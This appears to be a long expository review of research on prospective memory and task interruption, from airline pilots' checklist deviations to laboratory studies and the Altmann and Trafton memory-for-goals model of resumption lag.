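The 899 deviations cannot all be counted as memory failures, because Berman usually could not tell whether a pilot had forgotten a step or skipped it on purpose, and some deviations may have been sensible. The most common involved the announcement that the airplane was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. In 137 cases the pilot left it out or made it only after the automatic chime, a habit the management professor had described at the Detroit hearing two decades earlier.

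An average of 15 deviations per flight is also small relative to the number of chances to deviate. At one of the airlines, the checklists alone contained 197 items. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of opportunities, but this estimate is rough and counts several possible deviations for each item. If each of the 197 items counted as one opportunity, the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be a rate closer to 2%.

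Some of the deviations resembled what the crews had done before the take-off accidents. On 43 occasions a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it first, or said it was correctly set when it was not, as the first officer did at Dallas. On 13 occasions a pilot failed to call for a checklist, as the captain did at Detroit, but in 10 of these the other pilot suggested it. Having two pilots therefore worked well against forgotten checklists, at least in this small number of cases, but much less well against missed cross-checks, since crews corrected only one of 113.

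Interruptions explain only some of the checklist deviations. On 42 occasions a pilot left out an item, gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer, or did not announce that the checklist was complete. Some of the missing items followed an interruption or a deliberate delay, but in many cases Berman saw no outside disturbance.

Crews also differed a good deal. They made at most two checklist deviations on 31 flights and between 3 and 13 on the other 29. Crews who deviated often before take-off tended to do so afterwards too (the correlation for all deviations was 0.54). This supports the view, disputed after the Detroit and Dallas accidents, that some crews' working habits make them more prone to lapses. But the correlation could also arise because bad weather can last a whole flight, or because Berman was more alert on some days than on others. How well the pilots know each other may also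 matter, since those on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for the rest.

The crews' 18% correction rate is lower than in earlier studies. Klinect and colleagues reported 36% in 1999 from audits of airline flights, and Thomas and Petrilli reported 63% in 2006 from a simulator study. Dismukes and Berman suggest that their own figure is lower partly because Berman recorded very minor deviations. The figure also leaves out deviations that a pilot noticed but let pass, and a first officer might let a late announcement pass because pointing out every one would soon make the cockpit unpleasant. Monitoring captains pointed out 28% of the flying first officer's deviations, whereas monitoring first officers pointed out only 12% of the flying captain's. The observations cannot show whether first officers noticed less or were more reluctant to speak.

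### Why so few omissions end in accidents

Dismukes cites Boeing figures from 2005 of about one accident that killed someone or destroyed the airplane for every 1.14 million departures worldwide. If 15 deviations per flight were typical, there would be around 17 million deviations for every such accident. Almost all of them must therefore be harmless or corrected in time.

Most of the deviations seem to have been harmless in the circumstances. Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no visible effect except to weaken a safeguard slightly. For example, if a pilot forgets to announce that the airplane is 1,000 feet from the altitude the crew has set, the autopilot still levels off there. The omission matters when the crew has set the wrong altitude, but the two mistakes seldom coincide.

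Another 44 of the deviations, or about 1.4 per flight, put the airplane into a state that the crew had to notice and correct, such as a wrong heading or a wrongly set system. A later safeguard often helped them do so. On one flight the captain forgot to tune the navigation radio for the landing, and the crew discovered the omission while running the approach checklist, which included that item. Sometimes the correction came late. On eight of the 60 flights, the airplane was not yet steady on its proper speed and path at the height where the airline required crews to abandon the approach if it wasn't, but the crews continued. All eight airplanes were steady before they landed, one of them only at 200 feet.

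The low accident rate is therefore good evidence that airline operations can absorb omissions, but poor evidence that pilots rarely make them or usually notice them. Crews also get little warning that a safeguard has weakened, because skipping a check normally has no consequence. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrongly set pressurisation control during preflight preparations and again on two checklists, then mistook the cabin altitude warning for a take-off warning. They lost consciousness as the airplane climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

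## How people remember to act later, and why they fail

An observer in the cockpit can see that a pilot missed a step, but not what would have reminded the pilot to do it. Psychologists therefore study prospective memory mostly in the laboratory, where they control what a person has to remember and which cue appears.

### Events, times and habits

In an event-based task, a person means to act when something happens, for example to pass on a message when they meet a friend. Seeing the friend can remind them. In a time-based task, they mean to act at a certain hour or after a certain interval. Nothing around them changes when the time comes, so without an alarm they have to remember to check the clock.

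Bayen, in *Prospective Memory*, describes a typical prospective memory task as having a delay between forming an intention and the time to act on it. Habitual tasks fit this description badly, because a skilled person may never decide on a routine step beforehand. Someone who has promised to phone the dentist may remember at any time, prompted by a toothache or the sight of the phone. A pilot who misses the usual cue to set the flaps has no such promise to remember, so he is unlikely to notice the omission.

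Van Benthem and colleagues (2015), in *Prospective Memory Failures in Aviation*, tested how much the cue matters for a routine task. They had 101 pilots, from students to airline captains and military pilots, fly circuits in a Cessna simulator around an airfield without a control tower. On each circuit the pilots had to make six radio calls to tell other aircraft their position. Two calls came during turns, when the horizon moves and the pilot is working the controls. Another two came just after take-off and halfway along the leg parallel to the runway, when little changes outside.

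The pilots missed more of the calls with weak cues, and more calls when the terrain was difficult and the traffic heavy. Among pilots with low scores on a test of cognitive health, those aged 50 or under made 78% of the weakly cued calls and older pilots made 61%. The researchers classified the cues by judgement, and the calls also differ in other ways. For example, a pilot who has just taken off is busy climbing. The pilots missed calls even though they had received detailed instructions about them and practised them for four circuits, and so had probably formed a more explicit intention than pilots do on an ordinary flight.

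### Three accounts of how an intention comes back

Most experiments use a procedure that Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced in 1990. Strickland, Loft and Heathcote (2019), in *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory*, describe a common version. In the ongoing task, a participant sees strings of letters and presses one key for real words and another for non-words. The participant must also press a third key whenever a certain target appears. The researchers count how many targets the participant catches, and compare the participant's speed on the other trials with their speed when they have no target to remember. People are often slower when they have one, and researchers call the difference the cost. Much of the theoretical dispute is about what causes it.

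The psychologist Rebekah Smith argued in 2003 that people remember an intention at the right moment only if they are already giving some attention to preparing for it, perhaps without knowing it. Attention is limited, so on her account successful remembering should always slow other work. In her experiment, participants with six target words to remember slowed considerably on the ongoing task, and those who slowed the most caught the most targets.

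McDaniel and Einstein accept that people sometimes monitor for a cue in this way, but deny that they always have to. *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval* (2000) sets out their multiprocess view, in which a cue can also bring an intention to mind without monitoring. This depends largely on whether the ongoing task makes the person attend to the relevant feature of the cue. Suppose the target is the word "rake". Someone deciding whether "rake" is a real word has to process it as a word, which is probably how they thought of it when they learned the instruction, so the cue is called focal. If the instruction is to respond to any word beginning with "r", the cue is non-focal, because the task gives them no reason to consider first letters. The multiprocess view therefore predicts that people can catch focal cues with little or no slowing on the ongoing task, but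 will usually miss non-focal cues unless they monitor, which slows them down.

To separate the two accounts, researchers need to test people who are not monitoring. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) reviews several attempts to do this. In one experiment, the only target appeared after more than 500 trials, by which time most participants had stopped monitoring. They usually caught the target if it was focal and usually missed it otherwise.

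In another design, experimenters told participants to respond to a word such as "writer" in a later task and said they could ignore the instruction until then. When "writer" turned up early, participants took longer to respond to it than to comparable words, although they had no reason to be looking for it. The slowing might reflect only a vague sense of familiarity, so McDaniel and colleagues stopped participants at various points and asked what they were thinking about. None of the 82 participants mentioned the intention before the first target appeared, but about 40% did just after it appeared. This is good evidence that a cue can revive an intention in someone who isn't watching for it, but the process is unreliable, since about 60% reported no such thought.

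Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015), in *Slow down and remember to remember!*, gave a different explanation of the cost, known as delay theory. They proposed that people slow down on purpose, so that the intention has time to come to mind before they give their usual answer.

The theory relies on a model in which a person gathers evidence for each possible response until one of them reaches a threshold. The time to decide is

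decision time = (threshold − starting evidence) / rate of gathering evidence

As an invented example, suppose the threshold for answering "word" is 100, and the evidence starts at 20 and grows by 200 a second. The decision takes 0.4 seconds. If the person becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 120, it takes 0.5 seconds. It also takes 0.5 seconds if the threshold stays at 100 but attention to the target reduces the rate to 160. Both changes slow the average response by 0.1 seconds, but researchers can distinguish them by fitting the model to the errors and the full distribution of response times. If the intention takes 0.45 seconds to reach its own threshold, it is too late in the original case but in time once the person has become more cautious.

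Delay theory therefore predicts a higher threshold and an unchanged rate, whereas diverting attention from the ongoing task should lower the rate. In most of the studies that Strickland and colleagues review, having something to remember raised the threshold and left the rate unchanged, even when the experimenters stressed the importance of the target. This is evidence against the usual view that people respond more slowly because remembering takes attention from the ongoing task. Monitoring may still take effort, because people might use capacity that the ongoing task leaves idle.

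It is less clear whether the delay itself helps people remember. Ball, Vogel and colleagues (2020) describe research in which making participants wait 600 milliseconds before responding eliminated the advantage of focal cues. Anderson and McDaniel point out in *Retrieval in prospective memory* that if non-focal cues require only waiting, a single process could explain performance with both kinds of cue.

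Another experiment suggests that delaying a response does not help people remember. In *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory*, Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel told some participants to respond cautiously and not look for targets, and told others to check for a target on every trial. According to Strickland and colleagues, the cautious group required more evidence before giving the usual answer, but caught no more targets than people with ordinary instructions and fewer than those who checked. Strickland and colleagues object that telling people not to look may have cancelled out the benefit of the delay. But in their own two experiments, with almost 4,000 trials per participant, success depended much more on how little evidence people required before acting on the intention than on how long they held back the usual answer. So delay theory explains why people slow down better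 than it explains why they remember.

All of these accounts imply that a person who is absorbed in other work and meets no good cue is likely to forget to act. People also tend to monitor less after longer delays, according to studies cited by Leung and colleagues (2025).

### Forgetting within seconds

In the experiments described so far, participants could act as soon as they noticed the target. People at work often have to wait after noticing a cue, like the crews who were told to change radio frequency later in the approach. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues studied this delay by asking participants who saw a target word to finish their current task before pressing a key.

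People who had just remembered an intention sometimes forgot to carry it out if they had to wait even a few seconds, according to Dodhia and Dismukes's summary of papers including *Forgetting of intentions in demanding situations is rapid* (2003). People forgot considerably more often if another task interrupted them during the wait.

Neither a failure to notice the cue nor a long retention interval can explain such lapses. McDaniel and colleagues suggested in 2004 that they occurred partly because the new cue, the end of a task, was less specific than the word participants had been waiting for. In the same study, a blue dot in the corner of the screen reversed the harm from the interruption. The participants had apparently kept the instruction in memory but needed a reminder.

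Some people remember better after a delay than others. Ball and colleagues (2013) compared people with high and low working memory capacity, roughly the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The high-capacity group remembered more after both a shorter and a longer delay, and adding an interrupting task to the longer delay widened the gap. Ball and colleagues suggest that high-capacity people may be better at recovering an intention after their attention has left it, rather than simply better at keeping it in mind.

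### Why people fail to return after an interruption

The end of a task is also the cue for returning from an interruption. In the basic version of their experiment, Dodhia and Dismukes found that students returned to an interrupted block of questions only about half the time. They blamed three features of interruptions: the abrupt start, the new work that follows at once, and the lack of a clear signal at the end. They changed the procedure to test each one.

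People remember better when they plan when and where they will act. Dodhia and Dismukes tested a four-second pause before the interrupting block, to make the interruption less abrupt and give students time to form such a plan. One group saw a message during the pause asking them to remember to return to the interrupted task. Another group saw a blank screen, to test whether the time mattered more than the message.

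In the basic version, a screen announcing the next section appeared for only 2.5 seconds after each block. To delay the new work, Dodhia and Dismukes lengthened this pause to 8–12 seconds for another group and added a countdown showing the students how much time they had.

A second experiment tested the effect of marking the end of an interruption. Its 24 students saw the words "End of interruption" after three of their five interruptions but not after the other two.

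| Experiment | Change to the procedure | Interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 48% |
| First | Four-second reminder before the interrupting block | 65% |
| First | Four-second blank screen before the interrupting block | 65% |
| First | Pause of 8–12 seconds after each block, with a countdown | 88% |
| Second | None | 52% |
| Second | "End of interruption" message | 90% |

The reminder and the blank screen had equal results, which suggests that the students needed time more than instructions. In a forerunner of this study, *A Task Interrupted Becomes A Prospective Task* (2003), Dodhia and Dismukes found that a four-second reminder helped, but they had no blank screen for comparison. They also expected students to forget more often when the interrupting task resembled the interrupted one, but found no significant difference. The dissimilar tasks took longer, however,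 which may have hidden an effect.

The changes at the end of the interruption helped more than those at the beginning. Dodhia and Dismukes infer that, at least in their procedure, a good cue on return helps more than better preparation on leaving. The comparison is not quite fair, because the pause at the end was longer and came with a countdown that may itself have prompted students to wonder whether they had forgotten something. Only 15 students had the long pause, and the researchers tested them after the other groups.

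It is also unclear why the "End of interruption" message worked. It marked the moment to return, but the word "interruption" may also have reminded students that they had something to return to. Reminders don't always help. Dodhia and Dismukes cite a simulated air traffic control task in which a cue that stayed in view made no difference.

Across the first experiment, about half of the returns came after the next block had begun, and all of these came during its first question. The students took about nine seconds per question on average. They could have returned at any point in the block, but none remembered to do so after the first question.

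### Do unfinished tasks stay in mind?

Many people believe that an unfinished task stays on their mind until they complete it. The idea owes much to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who proposed in 1926 that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person fulfils it. Two researchers he inspired tested different consequences of this idea. Zeigarnik reported that people recalled more of their interrupted tasks than of their completed ones. Ovsiankina reported in 1928 that people tended to resume interrupted tasks without being asked. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined the results of 59 publications on these two effects.

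Ghibellini and Meier found no general advantage in recall for interrupted tasks. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one. Zeigarnik's figure was 1.9, but she calculated a ratio for each participant and then averaged the ratios, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, a ratio of 2, and another recalls the reverse, a ratio of 0.5. The average ratio is 1.25, although between them they recalled twelve of each. When Ghibellini and Meier compared the group averages instead, Zeigarnik's figure fell to 1.61, which is still well above what most later researchers found.

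The effect may depend on circumstances. The ratio was 1.07 in experiments with a deliberately relaxed atmosphere and 0.88 when experimenters presented the tasks as a test of ability. In a 1944 study, participants recalled more of the completed tasks if a demanding activity followed, and more of the interrupted ones if an easy activity followed, such as reading. Interruptions at work are often demanding, so these results give little reason to expect that people will remember the unfinished task better than finished ones.

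Ovsiankina's finding has held up better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, though individual publications ranged from 36% to 100%. Ghibellini and Meier note that 67% is above the chance rate of 50%, but it is hard to see why chance should be 50% when people could do several other things or nothing. They advise against treating 67% as an absolute measure because the experimenters used such different methods.

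A tendency to resume a task is also different from remembering to resume it. In many of these experiments, the experimenter left the room or made participants wait, and recorded whether they went back to an interrupted task, such as a puzzle. Participants had free time and the puzzle was still available, so seeing it may have been enough to make them resume. The students in Dodhia and Dismukes's basic procedure had neither free time nor the interrupted task in view.

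A small study from 1969 suggests that people can resume a task without remembering it. The participants included patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia. Some of them went back to an interrupted puzzle even though they could not recall it. They may have done so out of boredom, since they had to wait 20 minutes, and the experimenter admitted that his manner or passing remarks might have influenced them.

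The urge to finish may also be weaker in paid work. In a 1982 experiment with 40 students, those who knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part resumed an interrupted jigsaw less often than those who did not. The researchers thought the payment gave the students a different goal, which they could achieve without finishing the puzzle.

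## The memory-for-goals model and the resumption lag

Lewin held that an unfinished intention keeps its tension until the person fulfils it. Similarly, many later computer models of thinking kept goals in a special memory where they did not fade. Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue in *Memory for goals* that goals are ordinary memories, so they fade when unused and newer goals can displace them. Researchers have since tested this model by interrupting people, usually for less than a minute, and measuring the resumption lag.

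### The goal stack

In computing, a stack is a list in which the last item added is the first to come off, like a pile of plates. If people kept their goals in a stack, a baker who answered the phone while making bread would put the call on top of the bread. When he hung up, the call would come off and he would return to the bread with his place in the recipe intact. He could not forget to return, and a long call would do no more harm than a short one.

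Altmann and Trafton think the stack began as a convenience. Early programs solved problems by breaking a large goal into smaller ones. Their designers wanted to study that process rather than memory, so they let the programs recover every goal perfectly. Psychologists later cited the stack as grounds for believing that goals have a special status in memory. Even the developers of ACT-R, a theory of cognition that researchers can run as a computer program, had doubts about the stack they had built into it. The stack also conflicted with evidence that people choose among pending goals in idiosyncratic orders when the task lets them, and that they forget some kinds of goals, such as taking the original out of a photocopier once they have the copies, more than others.

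Altmann and Trafton therefore switched off the stack in ACT-R and asked whether its ordinary memory could do the same job.

### Interference, strengthening and priming

In the memory-for-goals model, a person deciding what to do next retrieves whichever goal has the highest activation at that moment. Three constraints determine whether that goal is the right one.

Old goals fade gradually, so memory always holds a clutter of them. The interference level is the expected activation of the most active goal other than the one the person needs. A goal above this level is more likely to come to mind than any of its competitors, but it may not, because activation also fluctuates at random.

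The strengthening constraint is that a person has to attend to a new goal repeatedly to raise it above the clutter, and each repetition takes about a tenth of a second. But a strengthened goal stays active after the person has finished with it and interferes with later ones. Altmann and Trafton calculated that one to two seconds of strengthening is about right for someone who forms a new goal every seven seconds. With half a second, each goal becomes too weak to retrieve before the next one arrives, while with three seconds, the old goals remain so active that the current one stands out less clearly.

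The priming constraint applies to goals that a person has put aside. By the time the person returns, newer goals are more active than the old one, which can come back only if a cue adds to its activation. The cue must already be linked to the goal, which requires the person to have had both in mind together before leaving. If the baker thinks "salt next" while looking at the spoon in the bowl, seeing the spoon later can bring the step back. A spoon that somebody else puts there during the call has no such link. A cue can also be a thought, as when finishing one step of a familiar procedure brings the next to mind.

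### Calculating activation

The model uses a short formula for the activation of a goal before any cue adds to it:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, T is the goal's age in seconds, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of retrievals adds 0.69 to the activation, and quadrupling the goal's age subtracts the same amount. Measuring T in other units would shift every goal's activation equally, so it would not change which goal has the highest activation.

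Suppose an analyst forms a goal, retrieves it 20 times in two seconds, and is then interrupted for 30 seconds. When she returns, the goal is 32 seconds old. The last goal of the interrupting task is five seconds old, and she has retrieved it 10 times.

| Goal at the moment of return | n | T | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary task, two seconds before the interruption | 20 | 32 | 1.26 |
| Last goal of the interrupting task | 10 | 5 | 1.50 |
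| Primary task, eight seconds of preparation before the interruption | 40 | 38 | 1.87 |

Without a cue, the analyst is more likely to think of the interrupting task, even though she has finished it. A cue would have to add more than 0.24 to the old goal's activation to reverse this. If she had retrieved the goal 40 times during eight seconds of preparation before she left, it would have the highest activation without any cue. It would lose that advantage after 72 seconds away, when its activation would also have fallen to 1.50.

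Trafton and colleagues recommend the short formula only for periods of up to a few tens of seconds. For longer periods they point to the fuller equation in ACT-R:

activation = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d) + b

Each t is the time since one of the retrievals, d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5, and b is a starting value, which they set to zero. With d at 0.5, a retrieval one second ago contributes 1 to the sum, and one from 100 seconds ago contributes 0.1. If the retrievals are evenly spaced over the goal's life, the equation reduces to the short formula plus a constant that is the same for every goal. An interrupted goal's retrievals are not evenly spaced, because they all come before the interruption. This makes little difference in the example, where the fuller equation gives about 1.28, 1.55 and 1.93, in the same order.

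### The Tower of Hanoi

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes on three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player first has to move the smaller ones out of the way, which means putting off one goal after another and coming back to each.

Their simulation strengthened each goal during planning and used the disks as cues, so uncovering a disk primed the goal of moving it to a particular peg. They compared the simulation with an earlier experiment by John Anderson's group, in which people took 9.7 seconds on the first move of a four-disk puzzle and two to three seconds on most of the others. The long first move fits the strengthening constraint, because the player forms several goals in a row then.

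The simulation accounted for 99% of the variation in move times with four disks and 95% with five. Altmann and Trafton then disabled its retrieval of goals, so it had to plan again from the beginning whenever it needed a goal. The share it explained for five disks fell to 52%, but its predictions for four disks remained fairly close. So only the harder five-disk puzzle gives much evidence that people were remembering goals rather than working them out again.

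A simulation with a goal stack matched the move times equally well but, unlike people, it never made a wrong move. Altmann and Trafton therefore used their own simulation, without changing it, to predict how many moves people would need.

| Puzzle | Fewest possible moves | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four disks | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Five disks | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

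Both predictions are within 10% of the observed figures. The match is less close for unnecessary moves alone. With four disks, the simulation made 2.7 of these and people made 4.2. The simulation did predict that a fifth disk would make errors far more common, which is a demanding test for a model fitted only to times.

The puzzle differs considerably from an interruption at work. The players put off their own goals, often for only five to ten seconds, and the goals all belonged to one task. Altmann and Trafton also showed only that cues such as the disks would be enough, and had no direct evidence that people used them.

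### Preparing during a warning

If the model is right, the interruption lag is a person's chance to strengthen a goal and link it to a cue. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who played a computer game in which they chose tanks, fuel and ammunition for attacks on three targets. In each of three 20-minute sessions, the computer stopped the game ten times. Each time, the players had to spend about 30 seconds classifying aircraft and missile sites on a simulated radar screen as hostile or neutral.

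Eight of the players saw an alert eight seconds before the switch. The game stayed in view, but the mouse and keyboard stopped working, so they could only look and think. The other nine had no warning. Everyone thought aloud, so the researchers could count how often the players prepared.

On average, players who were warned of interruptions prepared before or during 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, while players who were not warned prepared during 3.1. Neither group had been told to prepare. In about 62% of their preparatory remarks, players set a goal for the return, such as reducing a tank's load. In the rest, they repeated the state of the task, such as the distance to a target. Most of the remarks were about something visible on the screen.

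In the first session, the warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds. Players without a warning then improved with practice, while those with one did not, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in the second or third session. By the third session, resuming took slightly over a second longer than an ordinary action in the game. The warning's benefit had clearly shrunk, but the groups were too small to show that practice had eliminated it.

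The warned players were no faster or more accurate on the radar task, so they had not just benefited from a rest. It is less certain that their preparation helped, because the researchers varied the warning, not the preparation. Warned players also made no preparatory remarks on more than half of the occasions, although they may have prepared silently.

An eight-second wait that saves four seconds also loses time overall. Trafton and colleagues replied that one or two seconds should work as well, since under the model a goal can be strengthened in that time. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, tried shorter warnings with 375 students who played the same game. Lengthening the warning from 0.3 to 4.3 seconds reduced the resumption lag by only about one second. So a short warning helps, but it takes more time than it saves. It might still be worthwhile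 where a mistake on returning to the task would be serious, but the experiment did not measure mistakes.

The students resumed about equally fast whether they saw the game frozen during the warning, saw a dark screen, or could continue playing until the interruption began. This does not fit well with the priming constraint, since a person who cannot see a cue has less opportunity to link it to a goal. An experiment with another task did find a benefit from visible cues, and Altmann and Trafton suggest that cues may have mattered more in that task.

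### Longer interruptions

If goals decay, they should take longer to retrieve after a longer interruption, but early experiments showed no such effect. In 1989, for example, Gillie and Broadbent interrupted a computer game with simple arithmetic and found that later performance did not suffer, whether the interruption lasted 30 seconds or 2.75 minutes.

Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, used shorter interruptions and timed only the next move. The Tower of London resembles the Tower of Hanoi, but its disks are the same size and differ in colour, and the player has to arrange them to match a picture. Twenty students spent at least eight seconds planning a six-move solution to each puzzle. On some puzzles, a button appeared after the third move. Pressing it replaced the puzzle with a list of moods, from which the students had to choose. The interruption lasted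 six seconds with one list or 18 seconds with three.

The fourth move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds when it followed the short interruption and about 6.1 seconds when it followed the long one. Interruptions that required almost no thought roughly doubled the time the students took to make a move they had already planned.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured the resumption lag after interruptions of different lengths. Students set a simulated video recorder to record a programme. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and they had to follow a moving airplane symbol with the mouse until the recorder came back. In the first experiment, with interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds, the resumption lag averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between actions when nothing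 interrupted them. The lag grew by about 0.03 seconds for each extra second of interruption.

A second experiment added interruptions of 23, 38 and 58 seconds. The average lags of 11 students followed this curve closely:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(seconds away)

The curve rises from about 1.24 seconds after a three-second interruption to 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. Each doubling of the time away adds about 0.13 seconds. Monk and colleagues estimate that the lag begins to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. A logarithm never levels off completely, so their estimate reflects what they could detect with so few students.

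The curve may explain why Gillie and Broadbent found no effect of interruption length. Lengthening an interruption from 30 seconds to 2.75 minutes would delay the first action by only about a third of a second, if the curve extends that far. An experimenter who measured performance on the rest of the game would hardly notice this delay.

### More demanding interruptions

Resumption also depends on what a person does during the interruption. Monk and colleagues interrupted a third group of students for 3, 8 or 13 seconds with a blank screen, the moving airplane, or a stream of spoken letters. For each letter, the student had to decide whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. The average resumption lag was 1.32 seconds after the blank screen, 1.61 seconds after the airplane and 1.79 seconds after the letters. Students also resumed at the wrong step more often after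 the letters.

Each extra second away lengthened the resumption lag more when the interrupting task was demanding, adding about 0.04 seconds with the letters and about 0.01 with the blank screen. Monk and colleagues explain this by rehearsal. A student with nothing else to do can keep retrieving the suspended goal, which raises n in the formula while T grows, but the letters leave little capacity for this. The results for the airplane were less consistent across experiments. Each extra second added only 0.01 seconds to the lag in this one, compared with 0.03 in the first two, and the researchers had no good explanation beyond greater variation among the students.

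Hodgetts and Jones found larger differences when they made every interruption nine seconds long and varied the arithmetic. In this version, the picture of the goal disappeared once the student began moving the disks.

| What the student did for nine seconds | Time to make the next move |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 1.99 seconds |
| Looked at a blank screen | 2.84 seconds |
| Solved up to four easy sums | 5.17 seconds |
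| Solved one hard sum | 6.80 seconds |

To test whether people simply find it harder to switch away from a difficult task, Hodgetts and Jones placed the sums between puzzles, when students had no unfinished plan to remember. The hard sum then had no reliable effect on how soon students began the next puzzle. Students also took longer over the sums in the middle of a puzzle, which suggests that they were trying to remember their planned moves while calculating.

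These results are a problem for any theory in which forgetting depends on time alone, because such a theory cannot explain why two interruptions of equal length have different effects. Anderson and Douglass proposed a model of this kind in 2001. They too abandoned the goal stack, but their model leaves out rehearsal and interference from other goals.

The results favour Anderson and Douglass on another point. In an early version of their model, Altmann and Trafton proposed that people strengthen a goal more if they expect a longer wait. In the first Tower of London experiment, the button sometimes showed how many mood lists would follow, and the students could look at the puzzle for as long as they liked before pressing it. They pressed it after less than two seconds on average, and they did not take longer when they knew the interruption would be long.

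The interference level does not easily explain the effect of difficulty either. If each completed sum leaves an old goal behind, four easy sums should interfere more than one hard one, but they interfered less. Hodgetts and Jones also doubt that rehearsal is the whole explanation, because the blank screen still delayed students by almost a second even though they could rehearse freely. They suggest that a hard task takes a larger share of the activation that cues can supply, leaving less to support the suspended goal.

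It is hard to choose between these explanations because neither group recorded rehearsal. A researcher can always suppose that people rehearsed when they resumed quickly and did not when they resumed slowly. To test the role of rehearsal, experimenters would have to measure it, as Trafton and colleagues did by having players think aloud, or instruct some people to rehearse and prevent others from doing so.

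### After the first action

A resumption lag ends with the first action, but the person has not necessarily recovered by then. In 2007, Altmann and Trafton timed the first ten actions after each of 13,377 interruptions of the tank game. The interruptions lasted between 30 and 45 seconds. The first action was the slowest, the next few were progressively faster, and the students returned to their usual speed after about ten actions, or 15 seconds. The slower actions added a total of between four and five seconds per interruption.

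Altmann and Trafton explain the gradual recovery by supposing that a person doing a complex task has many connected things in mind, such as the current plan, its steps and the results so far. After an interruption, the person retrieves them one at a time, and each one primes those that follow. The time for each action is

response time = F × e^−A

where F is a scale for the person's overall speed and A is the priming from everything retrieved so far. If each item primes its neighbour by 0.5, the next one along by 0.25 and so on, A is 0 for the first action, 0.5 for the second and 0.75 for the third, and it approaches 1. With F at four seconds, close to the average in the experiment, the first action takes 4.0 seconds, the second 2.4 and the third 1.9, and later ones settle at about 1.5. On these figures, the first action accounts for about 60% of the total delay, and a study that measured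 only the resumption lag would miss the rest.

As the students became more familiar with the game, their pattern of recovery changed, and the model could represent this change as stronger links between the items. That is plausible, but Altmann and Trafton estimated the strength of the links from the same response times that the model was meant to explain. They also acknowledge that the change could be a warm-up effect, in which retrieving a single item becomes faster with repetition.

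The explanation differs from the one they gave in 2002. A person who has to rebuild a set of connected memories cannot recover completely by retrieving one well-prepared goal. This may be why four more seconds of warning helped so little, and why the warning affected the first action but not the later ones.

### Other explanations for the delay

A longer interruption gives a memory more time to decay, but it also gives the person more time to do and think about other things, so critics of decay attribute the longer lags to interference. Monk and colleagues accept that interference is important and argue only that decay also contributes. In an earlier experiment, Monk found that people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, although frequent interruptions should leave more old goals to interfere. In the 2008 experiments, the lag also grew slightly with time away when the screen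 was blank. That result is not conclusive, because a student looking at a blank screen for 13 seconds may still think about something else.

The shape of Monk and colleagues' curve is also weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. They expected the lag to follow a logarithm because the formula for activation contains one. But ACT-R converts activation into time with an exponential, as in the equation for recovery. For a single goal, this makes retrieval time proportional to √T/n, which grows with the square root of time. Between 3 and 58 seconds, a square-root curve with a suitable starting value stays fairly close to the curve they fitted. The results therefore support the general prediction that the lag rises quickly at first and then more slowly, but they do not confirm the exact equation.

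A person might also resume without retrieving a goal. In the video recorder experiments, the mouse pointer reappeared where the student had left it, and the display still showed which setting was selected, so the student might only have needed to remember, or see, where on the screen to continue. If memory for location had been the main factor, following an airplane around the screen should have been more disruptive than listening to letters, but it was less disruptive. This evidence is only suggestive, because the letter task was also harder.

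Other experimenters tried to remove such help. Trafton and colleagues moved the pointer to a corner of the screen during each interruption and deactivated all the windows, so that nothing showed which one the player had been using. The fuel, ammunition and distances were still visible, so a player could have worked out the next step from them. Hodgetts and Jones went further and removed the picture of the goal, so students could no longer compare the disks with it and plan again. The interruptions still delayed them. They might have remembered the picture and worked out the move again, but that too would have relied on memory.

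Whether people retrieve a goal from memory or rebuild it from what they can see may not matter much to someone who wants to reduce delays at work. It matters more when they can no longer see enough to rebuild the goal. An interrupted baker may be able to resume from the recipe and a half-filled bowl, but he could not work out from them that he had decided to use less salt than the recipe called for.

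### From seconds to hours

None of these tests used interruptions longer than a minute, and Monk and colleagues say their results support no conclusions about longer ones. Extrapolating their curve would give a resumption lag of 2.6 seconds after an hour and 3.0 seconds after eight hours. Those figures might be right for pressing the next button on a video recorder, but they are hard to believe for someone returning to a report or a computer program, who may have to read for several minutes before doing anything.

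The activation equation predicts that after an hour, the activation of the analyst's unprepared goal, with its 20 retrievals, would fall to about −1.10. The fuller equation gives almost the same value. The goal would then need about 2.6 from a cue to exceed the 1.50 of the interrupting task's last goal, compared with 0.24 after half a minute. Preparing until n reached 40 would reduce this only to 1.9. If the equation holds over such periods, a few seconds of rehearsal can help with a phone call but cannot replace a good cue after a long absence. In practice n would be unknown, because a person away for an hour may think of the task several times, and each thought counts as a retrieval.

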